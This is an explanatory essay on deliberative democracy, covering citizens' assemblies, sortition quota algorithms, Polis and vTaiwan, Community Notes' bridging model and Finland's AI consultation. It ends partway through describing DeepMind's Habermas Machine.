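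In October 2025 the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab held a deliberative poll, described in *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, on the proposals in the Colorado Consumer AI Act. The act concerned systems that make predictions and decisions about people, rather than chatbots. Participants discussed consumer rights, the legal duties of companies that develop or use such systems, and the use of the systems in workplaces, healthcare and housing.

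| Sample | Participants | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 202 | 273 |
| Colorado | 52 | 67 |

The samples were small for an exercise meant to guide legislation. By the usual formula for a simple random sample, a result of 50% has a margin of error of about 7 points with 202 people and about 14 points with 52. In Colorado, whose law was under discussion, the poll could therefore reliably detect only large majorities or large changes of opinion.

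The lab had no power to change the law, so whether the poll had an effect depends on what the state does. Colorado has since repealed and replaced the act. Rose cites the repeal as an example of policymakers struggling to keep up with the technology and doesn't connect it with the poll.

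## Citizens' assemblies in British Columbia, Ireland and France

A *citizens' assembly* meets over weeks or months and, unlike a deliberative poll, ends with a vote on joint recommendations, which others can then accept, alter or ignore. The Canadian province of British Columbia set up the best-known early example to review how it elects its legislature, since politicians have an obvious interest in that question. The Liberal Party had lost the 1996 election despite winning the most votes. It promised the assembly before the 2001 election, in which it won 77 of the 79 seats with about 58% of the vote. Any new system the assembly recommended would go to a referendum.

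### From 23,034 letters to 158 members

The British Columbia Citizens' Assembly needed one man and one woman from each of the 79 electoral districts. *Making Every Vote Count* (2004), the assembly's report, describes how staff found them. Staff first wrote to 200 randomly chosen voters per district, matched to the local age distribution, and wrote to more where too few replied. They then invited up to ten men and ten women from each district to a local meeting, explained the work, and drew one name of each sex from those still interested.

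| Stage | People |
|---|---|
| Received a letter | 23,034 |
| Volunteered | 1,715 |
| Received an invitation to a local meeting | 1,441 |
| Attended | 964 |
| Won a seat in the draw | 158 |

Only 7.4% of those who received a letter volunteered, and they weren't typical. People over 70 made up 14% of adults but 7% of volunteers, while those aged 56 to 70 made up 17% of adults and 23% of volunteers. Staff could correct for age and sex because they knew both. They didn't correct for education or interest in politics, and the members were better educated than the public and more likely to vote. The members also seemed dissatisfied with the existing voting system, while surveys found the public fairly content with it.

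The draw produced no Aboriginal members, so the organisers added two. With the chair, this brought the total to 161. Aboriginal people made up about 4% of the province. A fair draw of 158 people would miss a group of that size less than one time in a hundred, so it is more likely that few of them received or answered the letters.

### What a hundred people can represent

If everyone drawn in a lottery agreed to serve, a sample of 100 would estimate the share of people who hold an opinion to within about 10 percentage points, 19 times out of 20. This margin of error is roughly twice √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share who hold the opinion and n is the size of the sample. The formula doesn't include the size of the population, so 100 people represent Canada as accurately as they represent Vancouver, as long as the sample is a small part of the population. Halving the margin takes four times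 as many members, because n is under a square root.

A ten-point difference matters when opinion is close. If 55% of the public supports a proposal, a random panel of 100 will lack a majority for it about 18% of the time, before any discussion.

Small groups fare worse. A group making up 1% of the population has a 37% chance (0.99^100) of getting no seat in a panel of 100. It also has a 37% chance of getting exactly one seat, in which case its representation depends on one person, who may disagree with most of the group. An assembly would need 299 members to bring the chance of no seat below 5%.

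### Quotas and equal chances

Because real lotteries draw from volunteers, organisers set *quotas*, which are lower and upper limits on the number of members with each trait. Quotas conflict with giving every volunteer an equal chance. Suppose half the population has a degree but 160 of 200 volunteers do, and a panel of 40 needs 20 people with degrees and 20 without. A volunteer with a degree then has a 12.5% chance of a seat, and one without has a 50% chance.

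This isn't necessarily unfair to the population. Graduates in the example were four times as likely to volunteer, but those who did had a quarter of the chance of a seat, so the two effects cancel out. British Columbia's rules produced similar differences between districts. A person's chance was one in two where only two people of their sex came to the local meeting, and one in ten where ten came.

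The calculation becomes much harder when quotas overlap. Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021), in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies*, give an example with five volunteers for a panel of three. Alice and Ciara are young women, Dan is a young man, Bob is an older man and Ella is an older woman. The panel must have two young members and one older one, with at least one member of each sex. Five panels qualify:

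- Alice, Bob and Ciara
- Alice, Bob and Dan
- Bob, Ciara and Dan
- Alice, Dan and Ella
- Ciara, Dan and Ella

The volunteers can't all have an equal chance of 3/5. Exactly one of Bob and Ella must serve, so their chances add up to 1 and can't both exceed 1/2. The three young volunteers share two seats, so their chances can't all exceed 2/3. The table shows each volunteer's chance under three methods.

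| Volunteer | LEGACY | LEXIMIN | All valid panels equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 7/12 | 2/3 | 3/5 |
| Bob | 2/3 | 1/2 | 3/5 |
| Ciara | 7/12 | 2/3 | 3/5 |
| Dan | 5/6 | 2/3 | 4/5 |
| Ella | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/5 |

The Sortition Foundation, a British organisation that recruits assemblies, used to select members with a method called LEGACY, which fills the seats one at a time and avoids choices that look likely to break a quota later. LEXIMIN, which Flanigan and colleagues designed, makes the lowest chance any volunteer has of being selected as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on.

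1. Start with a few panels that meet the quotas.
2. Calculate how probable each of these panels should be to make the volunteers' chances as equal as possible.
3. Search for another valid panel that would make the chances more equal, and add it to the list.
4. When no such panel exists, draw one panel from the list using the calculated probabilities.

The researchers compared the two methods on data from ten assemblies. In the largest, 1,727 people volunteered for 110 seats, so the average chance of selection was 6.4%. LEGACY gave at least one volunteer a chance of 0.03% or less, while LEXIMIN gave everybody at least 2.6%. LEGACY nearly excluded people with several traits that were overrepresented among the volunteers. By June 2021 the Sortition Foundation had used LEXIMIN to select more than 40 panels.

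Equal individual chances don't determine which people serve together. In the example, a lottery that never seats Alice, Bob and Dan together can give each person the same chance as LEXIMIN does. de Azevedo and Gölz (2026), in *Maximally Random Sortition*, count this as a drawback of LEXIMIN, which spreads its probability over only a few panels. They propose making every valid panel equally likely. In principle, an organiser could do this by drawing names at random, discarding any panel that broke a quota, and repeating until one fitted. With real quotas that would take far too long, but their faster method worked on 78 of 86 real selection problems. Its panels tend to have a wider mix of combined traits than LEXIMIN's. Individual chances are less equal, as Ella's 2/5 and Dan's 4/5 show, although another version of the method can fix them in advance.

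Combined traits matter because quotas for women and for young people don't guarantee seats for young women, as *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020) points out. A panel of 40 could meet quotas of 20 women and 20 young people with 20 older women and 20 young men.

Quotas also give volunteers a reason to lie. In the earlier example, a graduate who claimed to have no degree would raise her chance of a seat from 12.5% to about 49%. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) explains that LEXIMIN is especially vulnerable because it raises the lowest chances without limiting the highest. Limiting only the highest chances often leaves many people with no chance. Organisers can check a volunteer's age against a document but not her opinions, so a panel on AI that reserved seats for people who distrust the technology would have to rely on volunteers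 to report their views honestly.

### When voters had the last word

British Columbia's members spent the first months of 2004 studying voting systems, then held 50 public hearings and received 1,603 written submissions. Only one member withdrew. In October they chose among three systems by voting on them in pairs. The *single transferable vote*, in which voters rank candidates in districts that elect several members each, beat a mixed system of local and party seats by 123 to 31. It then beat the existing system by 142 to 11, which made it the Condorcet winner. The members voted 146 to 7 to recommend it.

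Most of the public had not followed any of this, so the referendum directly tested whether the assembly's conclusions would carry over to people outside it. The neighbouring table compares it with three later votes.

| Referendum | Support in the assembly | Support among voters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Columbia, single transferable vote, 2005 | 95% | 57.7% | Failed (60% required) |
| Ontario, mixed system, 2007 | 92% | 36.9% | Failed (60% required) |
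| British Columbia, same proposal again, 2009 | – | 39.1% | Failed (60% required) |
| Ireland, ending the constitutional ban on abortion, 2018 | 87% against keeping the ban as it stood | 66% | Passed |

The 2005 proposal won a majority in 77 of the 79 districts and would have passed under Ireland's simple majority rule. It did fairly well on transfer but failed on effect because the government had set a higher threshold. Four years later, support for the same proposal had fallen by almost 19 points. By then memory of the assembly had faded, both sides had public money for their campaigns, and voters could see maps of the large districts the system would create. The 2005 election had also restored a sizeable opposition, which made reform seem less urgent. Nobody can say how much each of these contributed, but the assembly's endorsement clearly wasn't enough to pass the proposal by itself.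 The ballot paper mentioned the assembly in both years, as did Ontario's.

Ireland's 2018 abortion referendum is the usual example of a citizens' assembly succeeding. Both the assembly and the public favoured change, but the assembly did so by a much larger majority. In the referendum, 66% voted to remove the constitutional ban and let parliament legislate. The assembly's closest equivalent was its vote on whether to keep the ban unchanged, which 87% opposed. I-CONnect's *The future for citizens’ assemblies in Ireland* finds a striking match between the referendum result and the 64% of assembly members who favoured abortion without restriction, but that was a different question from the one put to voters.

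On 22 May 2015, Irish voters decided on two proposals from an earlier convention in which politicians sat alongside citizens. They approved same-sex marriage by 62% to 38% but rejected, by 73% to 27%, lowering the minimum age for presidential candidates to 21. If voters had simply been following the convention's advice, the two results should have been closer.

### Ireland's two defeats in 2024

On 8 March 2024, Irish voters rejected two more constitutional amendments, on the family and on care. The Citizens' Assembly (2023) had said they arose from the recommendations of its 2020–21 assembly on gender equality. But the government had written the text, which differed from what the members had recommended.

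| Subject | What the assembly recommended | What voters were offered | Voted yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | Protect family life, including families not based on marriage | Recognise families founded on marriage "or on other durable relationships" | 32.3% |
| Care | Replace the clause on women's duties in the home with a duty on the state to take reasonable measures to support care, at home and in the community | Replace it with recognition of care within families, which the state would "strive to support" | 26.1% |
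| Equality | Refer explicitly to gender equality and non-discrimination | Nothing | – |

The care amendment departed furthest from the advice. Democracy International, which campaigns for direct democracy, notes that it placed no clear obligation on the state and left out care outside the home. Those two commitments would have cost the government money. The family amendment came closer to the advice because it extended protection beyond marriage. But JURIST's *Ireland voters reject constitutional amendments aimed at changing the definition of family* (2024) reports that "durable relationships" also went against the advice of a parliamentary committee. Laura Cahillane, a legal scholar at the University of Limerick, told JURIST that opposition parties had warned of confusing wording and that the government had shown little interest in listening.

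The changes probably lost the amendments some supporters. The Jersey Evening Post quoted the view that campaign groups which would have backed the original wording didn't feel able to campaign for the government's version. According to an account published by CIVICUS, an alliance of civil-society organisations, the government also left itself only six weeks to explain the proposals. An opinion poll a week before the vote still suggested that the amendments would pass.

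The wording doesn't fully explain the defeats, since the family amendment did roughly what the members wanted and still lost by two to one. A yes-or-no vote also can't separate people who thought an amendment too weak from those who thought it went too far, as the Brexit votes showed. Voters never voted on the assembly's own text, so the defeats don't show whether it would have passed. The referendums do show that a recommendation can change a good deal before it reaches the ballot and still be attributed to the assembly.

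### France's climate convention

President Emmanuel Macron announced the Citizens' Convention for Climate in April 2019, after months of "yellow vest" protests that had begun over a fuel tax. Organisers recruited 150 people by telephoning random numbers and balancing the group by age, education, region and other traits. The group was to find ways to cut France's greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level by 2030, in a spirit of social justice. Macron promised that the proposals would go "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or directly into regulations.

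A promise like that requires proposals precise enough to adopt, so the experts had more to do than in British Columbia. Besides giving talks and answering questions, they helped members estimate the effects of their ideas, and a committee of lawyers turned the ideas into draft legal text. Louis-Gaëtan Giraudet and colleagues observed the sessions and concluded in a 2022 article that this input was significant but left members free to choose. The convention's refusal to propose a new carbon tax supports that conclusion, since many economists regard such a tax as the most efficient way to cut emissions.

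The members worked in five groups, on housing, transport, food, consumption, and work and production. In June 2020 the full convention voted on the groups' proposals in bundles and rejected only one, a plan to shorten the working week to 28 hours. Each member had studied only about a fifth of the subject closely, so most of these votes depended on trust in the other groups' work.

The convention produced 149 proposals. Macron immediately rejected three, including a lower motorway speed limit and a tax on large dividends, and accepted the other 146. In 2021 ministers claimed to be carrying out around 100 of them, wholly or partly. But that March, while the main climate bill was before parliament, the environmental news site Reporterre calculated that the government had adopted 10% of the 149 unaltered, modified or weakened 37%, and rejected 53%.

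Much of the difference comes from partial adoption. For example, the convention wanted to end domestic flights wherever a low-carbon journey of under four hours was available. The law set the limit at two and a half hours by train, which ended up banning only three routes. Whether this counts as a success depends on whether partial measures are included, but neither way of counting measures what matters, which is how much of the intended cut in emissions survived. The government also introduced a bill for a referendum on writing climate protection into the first article of the constitution, but dropped it after the two houses of parliament couldn't agree on the wording.

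The members rated the government's treatment of their proposals 3.3 out of 10 on average. By then they had formed an association, "Les 150", which the OECD cites as an example of members monitoring what happens to their recommendations. An AI company could get a similarly flattering score by adopting most of a panel's proposals in diluted form. This would be harder if the company published each proposal next to the rule it had adopted and let someone else judge the difference.

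### Lafont's objection

The philosopher Cristina Lafont argues in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that it would have been undemocratic for Macron to keep his promise in full and for all the proposals to become law. Her argument concerns the people who were not members of the assembly.

An assembly's claim to speak for the public depends on its members resembling everybody else, and they do so less as they learn and change their minds. When the assembly ends, the government asks other citizens to accept conclusions they haven't reached, from people they didn't choose and can't remove. The usual justification is that these citizens would have agreed if they had taken part. Lafont replies that individual citizens can't know this and are therefore being asked to defer blindly. They might have ended up in the minority, and a member of the same age and sex from the same town may not share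 their values.

Lafont thinks minipublics can usefully challenge a complacent majority or alert the public to a neglected issue, as long as the public then has to be persuaded. She opposes giving minipublics the power to decide.

One reply is that people routinely defer to judges, central bankers and members of parliament who have read bills that their voters haven't. The political theorist Hélène Landemore, who wants assemblies chosen by lot to have real legislative power, sees no reason to hold them to a stricter standard than elected ones. This argument has some merit, but voters can at least choose a party whose general views they know and vote it out later. They can't do either with assembly members who are chosen by lot and disperse when their work is done.

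The political theorists Michael MacKenzie and Mark Warren have developed another reply, that deference needn't be blind. A busy voter can ask whether the members had anything to gain, whether they heard both sides, and how far they agreed. From the level of agreement, she can roughly estimate how likely she would have been to side with the majority. In British Columbia, 146 of 153 members voted for the recommendation. If they were a fair sample, a voter picked at random would have had about a 95% chance of ending up on the same side. After a vote of 80 to 73, the chance would have been 52%, which would have given her almost no guidance. The assumption of a fair sample is the weak point, since more than nine in ten of the people who received a letter in British Columbia never volunteered. A voter who knows that she differs from the members in some relevant way should also discount the figure.

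Most of Lafont's objection does not apply when a referendum follows, because voters can reject the assembly's advice. The objection is therefore weak against British Columbia and the Irish abortion vote, where the assemblies only decided or influenced what went on the ballot. It is much stronger where a government or company adopts a panel's conclusions directly. If those conclusions became the rules of an AI system used by millions of people, those people would be living under decisions they had no part in, and they might be unable to reverse them by voting.

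### Whether the public trusts the advice

The evidence suggests that people give some weight to an assembly if they have heard of it. Fred Cutler, Richard Johnston and colleagues surveyed British Columbians during the 2005 campaign and found that those who knew about the assembly were more likely to support its proposal. Some trusted the members because they were ordinary people, and others because they had become well informed. But people who knew about the assembly may differ in other ways from those who didn't, so the survey can't show that this knowledge changed their votes.

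A cleaner test comes from Oregon, where a panel of 24 citizens studied a 2010 ballot measure on longer minimum prison sentences and 21 of them opposed it. The state printed their reasons in the pamphlet it sends to all voters. In an online experiment, John Gastil and colleagues showed the panel's statement to some participants, and support for the measure fell sharply among those who read it. The measure still passed, and many voters had never heard of the panel.

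In a 2020 study of Northern Ireland, James Pow, Lisa van Dijk and Sofie Marien found that people were more willing to accept a minipublic's decision if they thought its members were like themselves. Representation therefore has a practical value beyond fairness, though this depends on what people believe about the members rather than on the panel's actual demographics.

In a survey experiment with 3,102 Belgians, which van Dijk and Jonas Lefevere published in 2023, people supported the political system more when a government adopted all of a minipublic's recommendations than when politicians decided alone. Support was lowest when the government held a minipublic but didn't adopt its recommendations. The experiment used invented cases, and real governments usually adopt some of the recommendations, as France's did. Still, the results suggest that a sponsor should promise only what it is prepared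 to carry out.

### The European Citizens' Panels

Assemblies have become routine in parts of Europe. The OECD counted 41 permanent or otherwise institutionalised arrangements in 2023, up from 22 in 2020, most of them local or regional. In Germany, organisers launched or completed 58 minipublics in 2025, according to Bürgerrat's *2025 review* (2026), which puts the country's total at more than 400. That is over half of the 733 listed for 34 countries in the OECD's database, which ends in 2023, so either the two use different definitions or the OECD misses many small events.

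The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, now runs citizens' panels of about 150 people each. They grew out of the Conference on the Future of Europe, a consultation in 2021 and 2022 that involved 800 citizens. The European Commission's *Share your views and help shape EU policies* reports nine panels and 1,300 participants. Every panel includes people from all 27 member states, and only a quota can ensure this. Malta has about 0.1% of the EU's population, so a simple lottery for 150 seats would select nobody from Malta more than 80% of the time. Guaranteeing Malta a seat gives each Maltese citizen a much better chance of being selected than each German citizen.

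The latest panel, on democratic resilience, met in Brussels in September 2026, online in October, and in Brussels again from 20 to 22 November. Interpreters let members speak any of 24 languages. The subject was very broad for three sessions. The Brussels Times lists political transparency, AI, social media, media literacy, inequality and crisis preparedness among the topics. The members gave the Commission 23 recommendations, which it said would inform its work.

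That is a much weaker commitment than British Columbia's referendum or Macron's promise. iDNES.cz's *Debata Evropské komise o budoucnosti EU není jen pro politiky* notes that handing over recommendations doesn't in itself lead to new rules. Some policy does follow the panels. Mehr Demokratie's *EU citizens' assemblies* reports that the Commission presented a strategy on fairness between generations in March 2026, after an earlier panel on the subject. To tell whether that panel had any effect, we would need to know what the Commission had intended to propose before the panel met.

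## Mapping mass opinion in Taiwan's vTaiwan and X's Community Notes

Citizens' assemblies include only a tiny fraction of the public. *Polis*, an open-source web application, lets thousands of people take part at once by voting on one another's statements instead of speaking in turn. Taiwan used it in 2015 to help decide how to regulate Uber. The social network X uses a related method on a far larger scale to choose which corrections to show beneath misleading posts.

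### How Polis works

An organiser poses an open question and usually adds a few statements to start the discussion. Participants see one statement at a time and vote agree, disagree or pass. They can also write their own statements but can't reply to anyone else's, which makes it harder to drag the discussion off topic. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) describe in *Polis* how their software turns the votes into a map.

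1. It puts the votes in a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. Agreement counts as 1, disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. It drops anyone who has voted fewer than seven times.
2. Most people vote on only some of the statements, so it fills each gap with the average vote on that statement.
3. It finds the two directions along which participants' votes differ most, using a standard technique called principal component analysis, and plots everyone on a flat map.
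4. People who voted on little land near the centre, because their rows consist mostly of averages. To correct for this, the software multiplies each person's distance from the centre by √(C/c), where C is the number of statements and c is how many the person voted on. Someone who voted on 25 of 100 statements moves twice as far out.
5. It sorts people who are close together on the map into between two and five opinion groups, using the number that separates them most cleanly.

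The software uses only the votes, not the wording of the statements, so it works in any language.

### Scoring support across groups

Polis then scores each statement for *group-informed consensus*. For each group, it estimates the chance that a member agrees as P = (A + 1)/(V + 2), where A is the number of members who agreed with the statement and V is the number who voted on it. The added 1 and 2 keep a few votes from counting as unanimity. If three members voted and all agreed, P is 4/5, and if nobody voted, P is 1/2. Polis multiplies the values of P for all groups to get the statement's score.

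| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement A | 80% | 70% | 90% | 0.504 |
| Statement B | 99% | 99% | 20% | 0.196 |

If the third group contains 10% of the participants and the others 45% each, B has 91% support overall and A has 76.5%. A simple count would put B first, but Polis puts A well ahead because it uses a *bridging rule*, which rewards statements supported across groups that usually disagree. *Group Informed Consensus*, by the Computational Democracy Project, which maintains Polis, presents this rule as a protection against the tyranny of the majority, since one small group united in opposition can greatly lower the score of a statement that everybody else supports.

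The score also depends on where the software draws the boundaries between groups. Suppose one statement has 90% support in one group and 60% in another, for a score of 0.54, while a second statement has 70% and 80%, for 0.56. If the software splits the first group into two groups with identical opinions, the scores become 0.49 and 0.39, so the first statement now ranks higher even though nobody has changed a vote.

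### From the Uber consultation to the e-taxi

vTaiwan grew out of the Sunflower Movement of 2014, in which protesters occupied Taiwan's parliament over a trade bill with China. Volunteers from g0v, a network of civic-minded programmers, ran it with the government's support. For the Uber consultation they invited taxi drivers, Uber drivers and passengers, and bought Facebook advertisements to reach people of both sexes across the country.

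Close to 2,000 people took part, and about 100 of them wrote nearly 200 statements. Moderators removed those that were unclear, irrelevant or repetitive. Small and colleagues analysed the remaining 98 statements and the 1,238 people who had voted at least seven times. (The German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung gives higher figures, of more than 4,500 participants and 145 statements.)

The participants split into a group that favoured Uber and a group that opposed it. This division accounted for 22% of the variation in votes. The map's second dimension, which mostly reflected attitudes to regulation, accounted for another 6.2%. Nearly three quarters of the variation therefore didn't appear on the map.

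Both groups still agreed on many points, depending on how people phrased them. Uber's opponents rejected the claim that taxi drivers had bad manners but accepted that taxi services could improve. The groups disagreed about whether Uber was already regulated enough, but both wanted fair rules and compulsory liability insurance.

A face-to-face meeting followed on 27 August 2015, and the transcript on archive.tw (2015) shows that transport researchers took part. According to Bertelsmann Stiftung, officials turned the meeting's proposals into a draft bill, and many of the proposals passed. Audrey Tang, who later became Taiwan's digital minister, says in another transcript on archive.tw that the consultation led to a new category of "e-taxi". These taxis can charge more than the meter when demand is high, but never less. They need not be yellow, and Tang describes an app that shows passengers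 the number plate and the driver's name.

City Monitor called the resulting law a capitulation by Uber to public consensus. But Fortune (2016) reported that Taiwan's cabinet planned to raise the maximum fine from T$150,000 to T$25 million, which Uber called a rushed decision taken without consultation. When the transport ministry issued another rule in 2019, Uber (2019) complained that the ministry had ignored 7,000 public comments. Uber had an obvious interest in saying so, but its complaints show that the 2015 exercise covered only part of what the government later decided. The e-taxi is the best evidence that the exercise had an effect, though this evidence rests largely on the account of someone closely involved. Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2019) interviewed drivers who had worked under three phases of regulation and found that they felt the rules made their work legitimate but also changed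 it fundamentally.

### Why the government stopped using vTaiwan

Participedia counts about thirty issues that the government took to vTaiwan, most of them about the digital economy. They included online alcohol sales and the sharing of sexual images without consent. In *Was vTaiwan such a big flop, after all?*, Noveck writes that over 200,000 people took part and credits the process with helping to shape 26 pieces of national legislation. She quotes Jason Hsu, a former legislator who helped create vTaiwan, as saying that it hadn't been used for any major decision since 2018. He thought legislators didn't take it seriously because nothing obliged the government to adopt its recommendations.

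The government could also refuse to send vTaiwan an issue. By contrast, on Join, the government's own petition platform, the responsible agencies must discuss any proposal that 5,000 people support and give a reasoned reply. Only 289 of 13,853 proposals, or about 2%, had reached that threshold by June 2022.

vTaiwan still exists. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) describes its consultation on AI regulation in December 2024, in which 104 people voted online and 44 people who had put themselves forward attended a workshop. Polis found five opinion groups among the online voters, or about 21 people per group. A case study by the organisation People Powered, quoted in *vTaiwanは2025年現在は政府支援を受けていない* (2025), says that volunteers now run vTaiwan without direct government support.

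### Community Notes

On X, volunteers write short notes that add context to posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate each note helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. Originally, a majority of raters decided which notes everybody else could see. On 28 February 2022 the company, then called Twitter, switched to a bridging rule. In *“Coherent Mode” for the World’s Public Square*, Megill, Barry and Small (2022) describe this rule and Polis's consensus score as two versions of the same idea. Polis sorts people into groups, whereas Community Notes places every rater and note on a single line.

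*Auditing the Auditors* (2026) sets out the model, which predicts how a given person will rate a given note:

predicted rating = μ + h + i + f × g

- μ is how readily raters in general mark notes as helpful.
- h is how much more or less generous this rater is than others.
- i is how helpful the note seems after allowing for everything else in the formula.
- f is the rater's position on the line, and g is the note's. Their product is positive if the rater and the note are on the same side and negative if they are on opposite sides.

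The software looks for the values that bring the predictions as close as possible to the actual ratings, with a penalty for large values. Nobody labels users as left or right beforehand. This method is called *matrix factorisation*, and companies such as Netflix have used it to predict which films a customer will like. X shows a note publicly if i is at least 0.4.

Suppose "helpful" counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0, μ is 0.3, and all raters are equally generous, so h is 0. Raters on the right have f = 1 and raters on the left have f = −1. Everyone on the right finds a note helpful and nobody on the left does. To match these ratings, 0.3 + i + g must equal 1 and 0.3 + i − g must equal 0. This gives i = 0.2 and g = 0.5, so X withholds the note. The equations don't include the number of raters on each side, so an 80 to 20 majority gets the same result as an even split, and recruiting more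 supporters on the right won't help. If 90% of each side had found the note helpful, i would have been 0.6 and X would have published it.

If only people on the right rate the note, the equations require only that i and g add up to 0.7, and the penalty determines the split. X's published settings penalise i five times as heavily as g, so i is about 0.12 and the note stays hidden.

A single line can miss other kinds of disagreement. A note might please both left and right but divide people by religion or nationality, and the model would still rate it as having broad support. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) tests a version with two dimensions. X has kept to one so far because extra dimensions can fit noise in the ratings, but it expects to add more as its data grow.

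### What Community Notes publishes

The strict rule has drawbacks. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas examined 1.76 million notes written between January 2021 and March 2025 and found that more than 90% never reached the public. Published notes took an average of 14 days to appear in 2025, down from more than 100 in 2022, but that is still too late for most people who see a post. Some of the hidden notes were surely wrong or unnecessary, so we can't tell from the 90% figure how many good corrections X withheld.

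Published notes seem reliable, at least on some subjects. Allen and colleagues (2024) checked 205 published notes about COVID-19 vaccines and judged 97.5% of them entirely accurate. *Community Notes* (2025) points out that, whatever the rating system, raters can't approve a correction nobody has written.

It is harder to say whether the switch to bridging reduced partisanship. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) compares the eight months before the switch with the seven months after it and concludes that the switch reduced polarization. But Russia invaded Ukraine four days before the switch, so the subjects of the notes changed at almost the same time.

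Bridging makes it harder for a campaign to publish a note just by sending in its own supporters, because the note needs approval from accounts that the software places on both sides. A campaign could create such accounts by having half its accounts rate other notes as a left-wing user would and the other half as a right-wing user would, before all of them approved its note. Blocking a note is easier, since opposition from one side may be enough. In simulations, Truong and colleagues (2025) found that a coordinated minority of 5% to 20% of raters could suppress helpful notes. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) lists some of the defences X has added to the basic model, including a search for cliques of accounts that rate together and a waiting period for more ratings before a note's status settles.

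The rules may also discourage honest ratings. If a note's i falls below −0.05, people who rated it helpful can receive negative feedback. Raters therefore have a reason to guess what others will think, which weakens the independence that the jury theorem assumes.

### Finland's consultations and who takes part

*What do you think Finland?* (2023), by Finland's public innovation fund Sitra, describes the fund's trial of Polis. About 18,000 people voted on the country's direction in September and October 2023. (Bertelsmann Stiftung, 2026, dates the trial to 2024.) Two years later Sitra used the platform, since renamed Voxit, to ask what limits the public wanted on AI in public services. It intended to turn the answers into a rulebook for developing and training public-sector AI systems.

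Sitra's *Summary* of the 2025 consultation reports 6,429 participants and 352,929 votes on 194 statements. These figures show several of the method's weaknesses.

Participation was voluntary. Sitra invited people through letters, emails, events, advertisements and social media, and didn't aim for a representative sample. A relatively high share of participants had higher education. A larger turnout wouldn't correct this, because 18,000 volunteers can be just as unrepresentative as 6,000.

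The votes also filled only about 28% of the table, and more than 1,000 people voted only once. If the people who skip a statement differ from those who vote on it, filling the gaps with averages will misplace the people who skipped it on the map. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) adds that principal component analysis wasn't designed for yes-or-no data. Sitra's platform found two opinion groups, with 81% and 19% of the people it could classify. A data analyst working on the same consultation found three, with 38%, 24% and 38%.

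Early statements have an advantage because more people see them. Polis partly offsets this by showing new statements more often, but Sitra still had to leave out about fifteen late ones that hadn't received enough votes. Moderators have even more influence. They accepted 171 of more than 560 statements from the public, rejecting many as repetitive, too general or off topic. Sitra's *What do you think about AI, Finland?* explains that if one narrow theme became too common, the organisers would select statements on other themes.

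Bridging rules also favour statements that are hard to oppose. The most popular statement in Finland, with 97% support, was that under-18s should learn to search for information without AI as well as with it. *Probably Approximately Consensus* (2026) argues that agreement means more when the issue matters to people, and an ordinary agree button doesn't record whether it does. Small and colleagues have proposed letting participants mark statements as important to them.

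### When one side is right

Two of the Finnish statements show how much the choice between a simple count and a bridging rule can matter. The percentages are the shares who agreed, and the last two columns are derived from Sitra's figures for the two groups.

| Statement | AI-positive group | AI-cautious group | Both groups combined | Consensus score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI must not make decisions affecting a person's livelihood, legal protection or health | 45% | 90% | 77% | 0.41 |
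| AI may help assess who needs health care if a human makes the final decision | 89% | 52% | 63% | 0.46 |

A simple count ranks the ban first, but the consensus score ranks the permission first, because it gives the AI-positive group as much influence as a group more than four times its size. Whether that is fair depends on why the smaller group disagrees. Its members have a good claim to protection if they would lose something important under a ban, but if they merely like the technology more, it is hard to see why 868 people should outweigh 3,799.

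On factual questions, agreement between opposing groups is useful evidence that a claim is true, because people with different sources and loyalties are less likely to share the same mistakes. But a lack of agreement doesn't show that a claim is false. If 95% of one group and 30% of another accept a true statement about vaccines, it scores 0.29, while a platitude with 85% support in both scores 0.72. The rule can't distinguish a false claim from a true one that half the public has been misled about.

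The same problem arises with moral questions. In the United States in the 1850s, a statement condemning slavery would have scored badly in any poll that counted slaveholders as one of the groups whose support was needed, and enslaved people would have had no vote.

A bridging rule is therefore safest where rejecting a statement does little harm. If X withholds a note, the post may be harmful, but no more than it was before. When a society chooses between policies, keeping the current one is also a choice, and a bridging rule gives supporters of the current policy an advantage. If such a rule directed an AI system, the developer would probably decide any question on which the public failed to agree.

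### Combining mass input with a small panel

Polis gathers many opinions but gives people little reason to study an issue or face a tradeoff. A trial called Waves, in the London borough of Camden, tries to combine it with the strengths of an assembly. (It uses other software, not Polis.) Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop*, by the think tank that leads the €1 million project, describes four phases:

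1. More than 1,200 residents said what would matter most to them if they or someone close to them needed social care.
2. A panel of 41 of these residents, drawn at random to reflect Camden's population, discussed the priorities in three online sessions.
3. The organisers put the panel's ideas to the wider public.
4. The panel considers the public's response and reaches its conclusions.

The third phase tests whether the panel's ideas win support outside the panel while they can still be changed. British Columbia's assembly learned this only from the referendum. However, the panel's 41 members came from people who had already chosen to answer the first question, and even a true random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points.

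Demos also tested whether the panel could work without a trained facilitator in every group, which would make it much cheaper to involve more people. In sessions where participants largely ran their own discussions, with software prompting those who hadn't spoken, between 83% and 93% said they had opportunities to share their views. But some groups sat in silence at first, and one participant reported that two others hardly spoke and seemed nervous. When Demos published this account in early 2026, the third phase was still under way, so the panel had not yet decided what to recommend.

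## The Habermas Machine and language models that speak for groups

Polis can show which of the participants' statements have broad support, but somebody still has to write a text that the whole group could accept. In 2023 researchers at the AI company Google DeepMind tested whether a *language model*, a system trained to predict and produce text, could write one. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, call their system the Habermas Machine. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement.

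The system works like a mediator who meets each person privately and then proposes a text. Participants never speak to one another.

1. Each member of a group of about five writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and drafts 16 candidate group statements.
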